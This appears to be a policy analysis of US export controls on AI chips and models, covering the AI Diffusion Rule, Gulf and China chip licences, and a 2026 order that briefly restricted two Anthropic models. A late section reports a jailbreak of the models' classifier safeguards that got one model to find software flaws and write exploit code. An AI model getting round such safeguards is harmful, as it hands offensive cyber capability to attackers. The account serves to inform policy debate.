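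Heim and Egan both thought published conditions were better than private negotiation. Heim cited the partnership between Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, for which officials had to decide case by case what to demand. Egan compared the usual process to the screening of foreign investment, where applicants submit their papers and receive a decision without seeing how officials reached it. Under the rule, a company would know beforehand what it had to do and would not need a new licence for each shipment.

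This argument works well for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where buyers of advanced chips already needed licences, but is much weaker for Poland and India, where they did not. Published conditions are easier to deal with than secret ones, but Polish buyers had previously faced no such conditions.

Egan accepted that the rule would damage trust in the United States as a supporter of open markets. She thought the damage to AI chip sales would be limited, because the supply chain was too narrow and specialised for other countries to replace. She drew a comparison with critical minerals, where the United States and its partners had complained for eight or nine years about depending on China without paying enough to diversify. But governments began spending much more on alternative supplies after China restricted rare earth exports in 2025, so countries may tolerate dependence on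 American chips only as long as they can get them.

### Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft

Nvidia, which sold most of the affected chips, objected immediately, PYMNTS reported. It called the rule misguided and said it would restrict technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. That claim was largely mistaken, because BIS extended an existing licence exception to let chips not designed or marketed for data centres go to any country outside the embargoed group. Nvidia had better grounds for objecting to the limits on data-centre sales, which would have capped its business in many growing markets.

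Ken Glueck, an executive vice-president of Oracle, argued in January 2025 that the rule would shrink the market open to American companies and hand much of it to Chinese competitors. Oracle also had reason to dislike limits based on a company's size, since it was expanding quickly abroad but was a smaller cloud provider than its main American rivals. SemiAnalysis wrote that the rule arguably made foreign expansion easier for the American companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

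Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, first said that the company could comply. In February 2025 he asked the Trump administration to keep the security standards but abolish the numerical limits for middle-group countries, warning that their governments would otherwise turn to China. His proposal would have suited Microsoft, which could afford the security standards more easily than a small competitor. It still had merit, because good security reduces the risk of theft wherever a data centre is, but it would not have addressed BIS's concern about a host government taking control of a very large cluster.

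Anthropic supported the rule. In a submission to the government, it argued that the rule would help the United States extend its lead by keeping China from powerful AI infrastructure, and it proposed stronger measures against smuggling. Anthropic buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers, so it had as clear an interest in the rule as Nvidia did.

### A divided European Union and other allies

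The rule put ten of the European Union's 27 members in the first group and the other 17 in the middle group. The European Commission objected on the day BIS released it. Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioners for technology and trade, said that European purchases of American chips were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. According to Egan's summary, the Commission complained that the rule broke up the single market, within which goods and companies are supposed to move freely.

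The rule would have interfered with the EU's single market. A German company could have bought any number of chips for Frankfurt, but would have needed a licence or validated status to put more than the small-order limit in Warsaw. A Polish company buying more than 1,700 H100s a year would have needed permission even for its data centre in Frankfurt, because the exception for allies also depended on where the company had its headquarters. A Czech university could not have used the small-order exception to buy a few chips through a German distributor.

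Poland had a further grievance as a member of NATO. Nineteen of the alliance's 32 members were in the middle group, including all those bordering Russia except Finland and Norway. The Polish government criticised the decision, and the Swiss government sought talks with Washington about its position. Companies in either country probably would not have reached the limits in 2025. The classification may still have affected investment, because a company planning a large data centre could avoid the limits by building it in Germany.

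In Israel, where Nvidia employs thousands of engineers, the rule would have affected AI developers more than chip designers. A separate exception let private companies outside the embargoed group receive chips for developing, manufacturing or storing chips. An Israeli company that wanted thousands of chips to train models could not use this exception and had to apply for a licence or validated status.

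India would have had the strongest objection to the quotas. BIS gave every middle-group country the same allocation, so India, with 1.4 billion people, could license only as many chips as Malta, with half a million. An Indian company could buy many more as a national validated end user, but only under an arrangement between the Indian and US governments and after giving BIS a list of its customers. A quota based on population or the size of the economy would have been fairer to India, but it would also have let a single country outside the first group accumulate a very large amount of computing power, which BIS wanted to prevent.

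The rule offered little to governments that had already cooperated with the United States on export controls and wanted to join the first group. They could seek a larger allocation by giving assurances, but BIS set out no procedure for moving into that group. Publishing one would have had little downside for the United States, and might have made the middle group look less like a permanent judgment on its members.

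### Whether buyers turned to Chinese chips

If companies in middle-group countries had bought Huawei's chips instead, American firms would have lost sales and the United States would have lost its influence over how those countries secured their data centres. Heim thought in January 2025 that this was unlikely to happen soon. He judged Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910B, to be at least four years behind Nvidia's, with worse software. He found only two models trained on Ascend chips among the about 250 whose hardware the research organisation Epoch had recorded in its database. A colleague who looked for Chinese AI chips in data centres around the world had found few. Heim advised checking again every year.

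The evidence since then mostly supports him. Feith reported in a 2026 analysis published by the Hudson Institute, a think tank, that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that Huawei's latest chip still lagged behind the H100, which dates from 2022. He cited estimates from the Institute for Progress that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with about 6.89 million from American companies. Huawei's output would be 0.9 to 2.3 percent of theirs.

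Huawei's highest estimated output is equivalent to 640,000 H100s, even on the generous assumption that each B300 is worth four H100s. Chinese companies also wanted Huawei's chips. The middle group's country allocations, at 49,900 H100s for each of 120 countries, add up to about six million over three years. Huawei could have supplied a few prominent projects but not replaced American suppliers across the group.

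These figures show how much Huawei could supply, but they are weaker evidence of how buyers would have reacted to the quotas, because BIS never enforced them. BIS also discouraged foreign buyers by warning in May 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere could violate American export rules. That month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei chips, and her office soon withdrew the statement. A buyer might therefore have avoided Huawei's chips because of American pressure, even if it preferred them.

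The prediction that buyers would quickly move to Chinese chips still looks wrong for 2025 and 2026, because Huawei could not make enough of them. It could be right over a longer period, because quotas would have given foreign governments a reason to pay for Chinese capacity, and steady foreign sales might have helped Huawei improve its chips and software.

Chinese companies have competed more successfully with open-weight models. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, the low-cost models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released around the same time were as important for international competition in AI as the rule itself. A company in Jakarta can run such a model on Nvidia chips, so a country may buy American hardware and still depend on Chinese software. The rule's quotas would not have prevented this.

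### The announcement of May 2025

When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, it said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Nvidia and the European Commission had made similar arguments. Exporters could continue to send chips to Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India without applying for licences. The licence requirements of October 2023 remained, so sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates still needed approval.

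According to *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, the promised replacement was to be "much simpler", and the administration indicated that it wanted to make agreements with individual governments. Steptoe expected such agreements to help the AI industry grow, but warned that different terms for different countries could fragment the controls and make it easier to divert chips to China.

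## Conditional licences for Gulf data centres and for chip sales to China

The Trump administration announced AI agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in the same week that it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. Sales of advanced chips to both countries still needed licences, so Washington was able to ask for investment and security promises in return for approving them. In December 2025 the administration also offered China conditional access to chips in exchange for a share of the sales.

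### The Gulf agreements of May 2025

On May 15, 2025, President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, announced plans for a five-gigawatt campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company already in partnership with Microsoft, was to build it, and American cloud companies were to operate much of it. The first project, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI and Oracle. Its first 200 megawatts were due to open in 2026.

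According to press reports at the time, a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies' data centres there. The Emirates promised to align their security rules more closely with American ones, guard against diversion of the chips, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those they built at home. Two months earlier they had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That is about two and a half times their annual economic output, so the pledge is probably an aspiration.

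Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion and raised the pledge to nearly $1 trillion that November. Its new state-backed AI company, Humain, planned to buy 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at first and several hundred thousand over five years. Humain also agreed with AMD on a $10 billion plan for 500 megawatts of computing power.

### From announcements to licences

None of these agreements was a licence. Microsoft was the first to get a licence, in September 2025, for its own data centres in the Emirates. It covered Nvidia GB300s equivalent to 60,400 of the company's older A100 chips. Microsoft already had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there under licences from the Biden administration, and was using them to run models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others for its customers. An A100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992, so the two amounts together equal about 26,000 H100s. Microsoft put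 its total spending in the country from 2023 to 2029 at $15.2 billion.

G42 and Humain waited until November 19, 2025, when the Commerce Department authorised each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The department said both had to meet rigorous security and reporting requirements but did not publish them.

G42's 35,000 authorised chips were a small part of what the governments had announced. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, and each rack draws roughly 140 kilowatts, so the chips need about 68 megawatts before cooling. That is a third of the power capacity of Stargate UAE's first stage and 1.4 percent of the planned campus's capacity. The authorisation was also fairly close to what the withdrawn rule would have allowed. If a GB300 is worth at most four H100s, it equalled at most 140,000 H100s, against a limit of 100,000 for a national validated end user in late 2025. The 500,000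 chips a year in the preliminary agreement would have far exceeded any limit in that rule.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, defended the Gulf deals partly by arguing that smuggling was easy to detect there. The chips come in racks that weigh about two tons, so an inspector can visit the data centre and count them. Such inspections are a good way to detect whether someone has shipped the chips on to China, but they do not show who is using the chips over the internet. Inspectors can check those customers only through the operator's records.

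### The American AI Exports programme

The administration also wanted to sell American AI to countries with which it had no such agreement. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which required the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports programme. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages of chips, data centres, models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care or farming. In each proposal, the companies must name their target countries and the federal help they want. Commerce selects packages in consultation with other departments, and the government can then support them with loans, loan guarantees and diplomacy.

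The order is meant to make other countries less dependent on AI from American adversaries, which is close to the argument Nvidia and Microsoft made against the quotas. Under the programme, one part of the Commerce Department promotes sales that another part, BIS, may have to refuse. Selected packages must still comply with the export rules, including any licence requirement. It is less clear whether the officials who review licences would feel free to refuse a package that the White House had just promoted.

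### Conditions for selling H200s to China

Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent. The decision followed a meeting with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). BIS put the policy into a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026. The rule moved the H200 and AMD's MI325X from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but only if the exporter could certify a long list of facts.

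The first conditions concern American supply. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, which rules out new designs made for China. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, and that making chips for China will not use factory capacity that would otherwise have gone to similar or better chips for American users. The claim about capacity is hard to verify because TSMC makes both the H200 and Nvidia's newer chips in Taiwan, and outsiders cannot easily tell what it would have made instead. In a letter to Commerce, the House Select Committee on China (2026) cited reports that Chinese customers might have ordered more than two million H200s and that Nvidia had asked TSMC about making more. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the committee's chairman also warned that a worldwide memory shortage might make the conditions hard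 to meet.

The volume cap limits exports of a chip to China and Macau to 50 percent of the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States, measured in TPP from the chip's launch to the date of the application. If Americans have bought two million H200s, China may receive one million. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) says this ensures that at least half the supply serves the American market. The cap is a little tighter than that, because one million is a third of the three million sold in the two markets. But each chip model has its own cap, and old American sales count towards it, so a chip that American buyers are abandoning can still go to China in large numbers.

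An independent American laboratory must test each shipment in the United States. It chooses its own samples and confirms that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application. It must have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee, and BIS can disqualify it at any time for any reason. The exporter then has to find another laboratory before its applications can return to case-by-case review.

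The remaining conditions concern the buyer. The exporter must describe the data centre's physical security and the customer's procedures for keeping out military users and companies on the Entity List. If the customer rents out computing power, the exporter must also list the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries. The customer may not pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

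Morgan Lewis called the checks on remote users a significant departure from BIS's longstanding policy that access to a cloud service is not in itself an export. BIS did not have to decide here whether such access is an export, because it can require a company that wants a licence to accept conditions that the general rules don't impose. The clause on weights likewise controls the transfer of a model between two companies in China. BIS has no inspectors there who could enforce it, so it must rely mainly on the customer's promises and the threat of refusing the next licence.

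### Collecting 25 percent

The government could not bill Nvidia directly for a licence, because the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act prohibits BIS from charging fees for licences. The Congressional Research Service raised both points when the administration began seeking a share of chip sales to China.

The administration collected the money as an import tariff instead. The January rule covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must enter the country before they go to China. On January 14 Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imported chips in two narrow ranges:

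| TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second | Chip in this range |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

The tariff exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and most other domestic uses, so in practice it falls on chips bound for China. Pillsbury pointed out that companies might avoid the tariff because customs law lets them import goods for testing duty-free if they re-export them within a set time.

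An import tariff avoids the constitutional problem on its face, though a court might look at its purpose. Nvidia is the obvious company to bring a challenge, but it has good reason not to, because it needs licences from the department whose policy it would be challenging. Vendors of encryption software kept quiet in the 1990s for the same reason.

### What BIS approved

Licence applications are normally confidential. On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to publish BIS's records for these chips. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*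 (2026) gives the main buyers:

| Buyer, with subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | |
| DiDi | | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | |
| BYD | 4,000 | |

These add up to 572,000 chips, and the remaining 308,000 or so went to other buyers. The January rule sets no limit per customer, but the figure of 75,000 appears seven times, so officials seem to have been applying an unpublished limit. If so, they applied it separately to each supplier, which let ByteDance and Tencent get twice as many chips by also buying from AMD through subsidiaries.

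If every approved chip was at least as powerful as an H200, the approvals came to about 13.9 billion TPP, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is more than the highest estimate of Huawei's output for all of 2026, about 640,000 H100 equivalents. It is also over 17 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let all of Poland buy under ordinary licences in three years.

### What reached China

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", Shepardson and Freifeld reported. By then BIS had approved more buyers, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE.

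By this time Beijing was the main obstacle. It set up its own case-by-case import licences, and the first deliveries under them came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company had to keep most of its American allowance outside the mainland. According to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026), Chinese officials had told companies they could import limited quantities for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and should use Chinese chips to run finished models. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each by November.

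The two governments' conditions were hard to meet together, because BIS would consider licences only for users in China and Macau, while Beijing wanted most of the chips kept off the mainland. Hong Kong met both conditions, since it is off the mainland but American export law has treated it as part of China since 2020. In November two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland.

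That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, and shipped very little before July. At $20,000 a chip, which is probably too low, those sales would amount to 120,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold, or the stockpile was smaller than the two people said. The tariff would have raised no more than about $600 million from that quarter's sales.

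On November 17 Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume. Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. By late October a server with eight H200s cost over six million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the export rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

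### Whether the China licences were a mistake

Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Congress in January that H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). According to testimony published by the think tank FDD (2026), a shortage of advanced chips is the main obstacle to China overtaking the United States in AI. The House Select Committee on China (2025) had made a similar case to the Commerce Department the month before. The committee wrote that Huawei could beat one of Nvidia's servers only by linking more than five times as many chips, and that a country's total computing power decides the contest.

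By that measure, the approvals were large but the deliveries were small. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, called the shipments "a rounding error" compared with the market, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). He also thought that approving about one in four of the requested chips suggested a real process. That share is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies may have requested more chips than they expected to get, and some requests may still have been pending.

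The choice of buyers is harder to defend. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent. All four are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some were added only after BIS had approved their licences. Every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low. Some of Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, suspects of being fronts for smuggling. BIS replied that several agencies review each licence and that it had told Congress about denials as well as approvals. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) quotes a defender of the rule who stressed that it bars military end users. The effect of that bar depends largely on whether officials count companies on the Defense Department's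 list as military end users, and evidently they did not.

So China's restrictions, far more than American ones, kept the chips out of Chinese data centres in 2026. The administration could not rely on them, because the Chinese government can lift them at any time.

### Negotiated licences and published rules

Negotiation wasn't particularly quick, though its supporters had expected it to be quicker than a 120-country rule. Microsoft waited four months after the Gulf agreements for its licence, and G42 and Humain waited six. Nvidia said the review for China took more than half a year. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an American company could have expected a decision on universal validated status within 30 days, and buyers in allied countries would have needed no licence. However, the rule set no deadline for national validated end users, so a Gulf company might have waited at least as long under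 it.

Leverage is a much stronger argument for negotiation. Because Washington licensed 35,000 chips for G42 rather than 500,000, it could check how the company handled the first batch before approving a second. It could also ask for things no general rule would contain, such as money for data centres in the United States. A published quota gives a foreign government little reason to offer more than the stated terms. This leverage works only on a buyer that badly wants the chips, though, and the administration made its concession to China before it knew whether Beijing would let the chips in.

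Published rules give companies some predictability if they last. The AI Diffusion Rule specified exactly how many chips a Polish company could buy, but the government abandoned it four months later. The January rule for China publishes its conditions but leaves the decision to officials, so a company can meet every condition and still be refused, or run into a limit of 75,000 chips that the rule doesn't mention. This is worse for a business than a known quota but better than a presumption of denial.

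It is hard to treat countries equally under either quotas or negotiation. The quotas gave India the same allocation as Malta, though India is far larger. Negotiation favours countries with money to invest and leaders who have access to the White House. Kenya, for example, cannot offer to invest a trillion dollars. Negotiation need not be arbitrary in every respect, however, since G42 and Humain received identical amounts.

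Negotiated licences are more exposed to political favour because they depend so much on a few people. In May 2025 MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, chose a digital currency issued by the Trump family's company World Liberty Financial to pay for a $2 billion investment. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs both MGX and G42. No public evidence shows that either government offered one deal in return for the other, but a published formula would have left less room for suspicion. Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The Congressional Research Service cites some former officials who worry about trading national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions, and who point out that the United States used to reject Chinese attempts to negotiate on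 such terms.

Companies lobby over general rules as well, as Nvidia and Oracle did in January 2025, but that lobbying is public and the rules apply to competitors too. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS had also planned to publish running totals of the chips it licensed for each country. For the China licences, the public learned who the buyers were only because a congressional committee voted to release the records six months after the last approvals.

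Congress could require earlier disclosure without giving up case-by-case decisions. Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would make the administration certify a licence for such chips to congressional committees 30 days before approving it, and would let Congress block the sale. His committee advanced the bill by 42 votes to 2, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Another month seems a short delay for exporters who already wait six, though members of Congress can show favouritism too.

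## The June 2026 order on two Anthropic models

The licences for the Gulf and China covered chips shipped to buyers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence for the use of AI models that stayed on their developer's servers. For 18 days the American company Anthropic needed permission to let any foreigner use either of its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

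### The voluntary review order of June 2

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a voluntary review of models that are very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order gave several agencies 60 days to design classified tests of these abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to select those partners. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

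Section 3 of the order ends by stating that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing new AI models. This limits only what agencies can do under Section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the power of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to control exports. So the Commerce Department probably did not breach the order when it imposed a licence requirement ten days later, even though the order seemed to rule this out.

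### From release to shutdown

In April, Anthropic shared its first Mythos model with a small group of organisations, warning that the model's ability to find software flaws made it too risky to distribute widely (Fortune, 2026). On June 9 it released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the general public. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) described it as the first wide release of a model from the more powerful Mythos class.

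The two versions shared the same underlying model, so the difference in risk depended on Fable's safeguards. The most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. When they blocked a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered it instead.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Their concerns reached the White House. According to Fortune (2026), senior officials then held several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow. David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

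At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

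The requirement took effect immediately. A provider can estimate a user's location from their internet address, but this does not show whether someone in Chicago is American or Canadian. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening, including Americans who did not need a licence. Its other models stayed available. By contrast, the cloud proposal of January 2024 would have given providers months to prepare for identity checks.

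Applying for licences would not have helped much in the short term, because an application has to name each recipient and use. That is practical for a shipment of servers to Abu Dhabi but not for a service that, by Anthropic's account, reached hundreds of millions of people.

### What the government feared and what Anthropic found

Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He apparently gave no evidence, and Harvard Law Review noted that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish why they thought so. Anthropic told Semafor that the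 White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, and that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It added that outside groups, including the American and British governments, had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before release, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

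Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, reports that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

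If this is right, switching off Fable did not deprive anyone of the abilities in Amazon's report. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and a report of a few successes does not establish the worst that a jailbreak could do. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, so officials had good reason to worry about any hole in the safeguards on Fable, which uses the same underlying model. But a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested and approved Fable before its release. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. On the public evidence, a worldwide licence requirement looks disproportionate.

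Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases, because no company can yet make a model that nobody can jailbreak. This is a convincing objection to treating every bypass as grounds for a ban. The government could have answered it by stating how serious a bypass had to be to justify a ban, but it published no such standard.

### The partial release and the withdrawal

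On June 26 Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the letter, in which Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The effect for five imaginary users would have been:

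| User | Licence needed from June 12 | Licence needed for Mythos 5 from June 26 |
|---|---|---|
| American in Chicago | No | No |
| Brazilian engineer at Anthropic, on a US work visa | Yes | No |
| Brazilian analyst at an approved power company, on a US work visa | Yes | No |
| American in Paris | Yes | Yes, unless employed by an approved organisation |
| Canadian lawyer in Toronto | Yes | Yes, unless employed by an approved organisation |

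The American in Paris needed a licence because Lutnick's order covered every destination as well as every foreign person. Anthropic described the order as being about foreign nationals, which was slightly narrower than the wording Bloomberg quoted.

The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, so the government first allowed the use of Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. This is understandable because officials could check a short list of organisations using Mythos but not the general public using Fable.

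Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, citing BIS's evaluation of the risks that the models "now presented". By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, had examined the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers considered both extraordinarily strong. That makes it harder to see why the old ones had justified a shutdown. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1.

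### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on a statutory provision and a regulatory one. The statutory provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The second was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that the items will be diverted to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The provision covers any item subject to the EAR, so BIS did not need to put the models on the Commerce Control List first.

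Both grounds fit the order poorly. Section 744.22 is about users in particular countries, but Lutnick required a licence for users worldwide. Mayer Brown called this breadth unprecedented, though it thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS's finding of risk some factual basis. BIS might argue that only a worldwide requirement would stop Chinese intelligence officers from posing as users in other countries, but that argument could justify restricting any product sold online.

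BIS has usually sent is-informed letters for much narrower purposes. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), it has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before publishing a broader rule.

The statutory ground also has a procedural problem. On June 18 four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick questions, reproduced in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their view, section 4817(b)(2) requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. If it had not, they asked what authority it had to skip that process.

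Both provisions also depend on there being an export, and Anthropic did not send its weights to Fable's users.

### What a foreign user receives

The question for a user abroad is whether Anthropic transmitted a controlled item out of the United States, and for a foreigner inside the country, whether it released technology or source code.

Letting someone inspect an item counts as a release only if the inspection reveals the technology. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not one. An engineer who walks past a machine in a factory has not received its design. Harvard Law Review considers Fable's users to be in a similar position, because they send questions and receive answers without seeing the weights, architecture or source code.

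The deemed-export rule excludes object code, which creates another difficulty for the government. If weights count as object code because nobody can read them, a company could give the whole file to a foreign engineer in California without a licence. The government therefore has to treat the model as technology, as BIS did with weights in its unenforced 2025 classification. That is reasonable for the weights, which Rozenshtein calls "the actual technology item itself". But Lutnick's letter named the models, not their weights, and Mayer Brown noted that it did not identify any item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use.

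The object-code exclusion does not apply to exports abroad. If Anthropic sent a copy of its software to Toronto, that would be an export whether or not anyone could read it. Anthropic's defence for serving a Canadian in Toronto is instead that the software and weights never left its servers.

The Harvard Law Review suggests another possible defence, the EAR's exclusion for software that has been widely disseminated. This defence seems weak for Fable because hundreds of millions of people could use the model, but none could obtain a copy and pass it on.

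### Three opinions on cloud computing

BIS had considered similar questions in three advisory opinions for companies that asked how the rules applied to them. In January 2009 BIS answered a company that let customers run programs on its machines over the internet. BIS concluded that providing computing power is a service and not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any item to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask customers their nationality. If a customer exported the results of a calculation, the provider was not the exporter.

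The opinion had two limits. First, a provider that sent customers controlled software or unpublished technical instructions would be exporting those. Second, American companies still needed a licence to provide any service they knew would directly assist certain weapons work, such as developing a missile in particular countries or a biological weapon anywhere. Even if hosted access is not an export, the second limit could apply to an AI company that learned a customer was using its model for such work. But it could not support a ban on all foreigners, because it applies only when the company knows the customer's purpose.

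In 2011 BIS concluded that cloud providers did not become deemed exporters by employing foreign IT staff, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2011), which also observed that BIS had put the burden of compliance on the customer. The BIS opinion has little bearing on Anthropic's own staff, because the technology on a cloud provider's machines belongs to its customers, whereas an Anthropic engineer works with Anthropic's weights.

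The third opinion is the closest to hosted AI. A company asked about an online shop where customers used programs on the seller's server instead of downloading them. BIS concluded in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) that this did not export software. The foreign user sends data to the server and receives the processed data back. The programs included encryption software that some foreign governments could not have downloaded without a licence, but BIS decided that those governments could use it on an American server without one.

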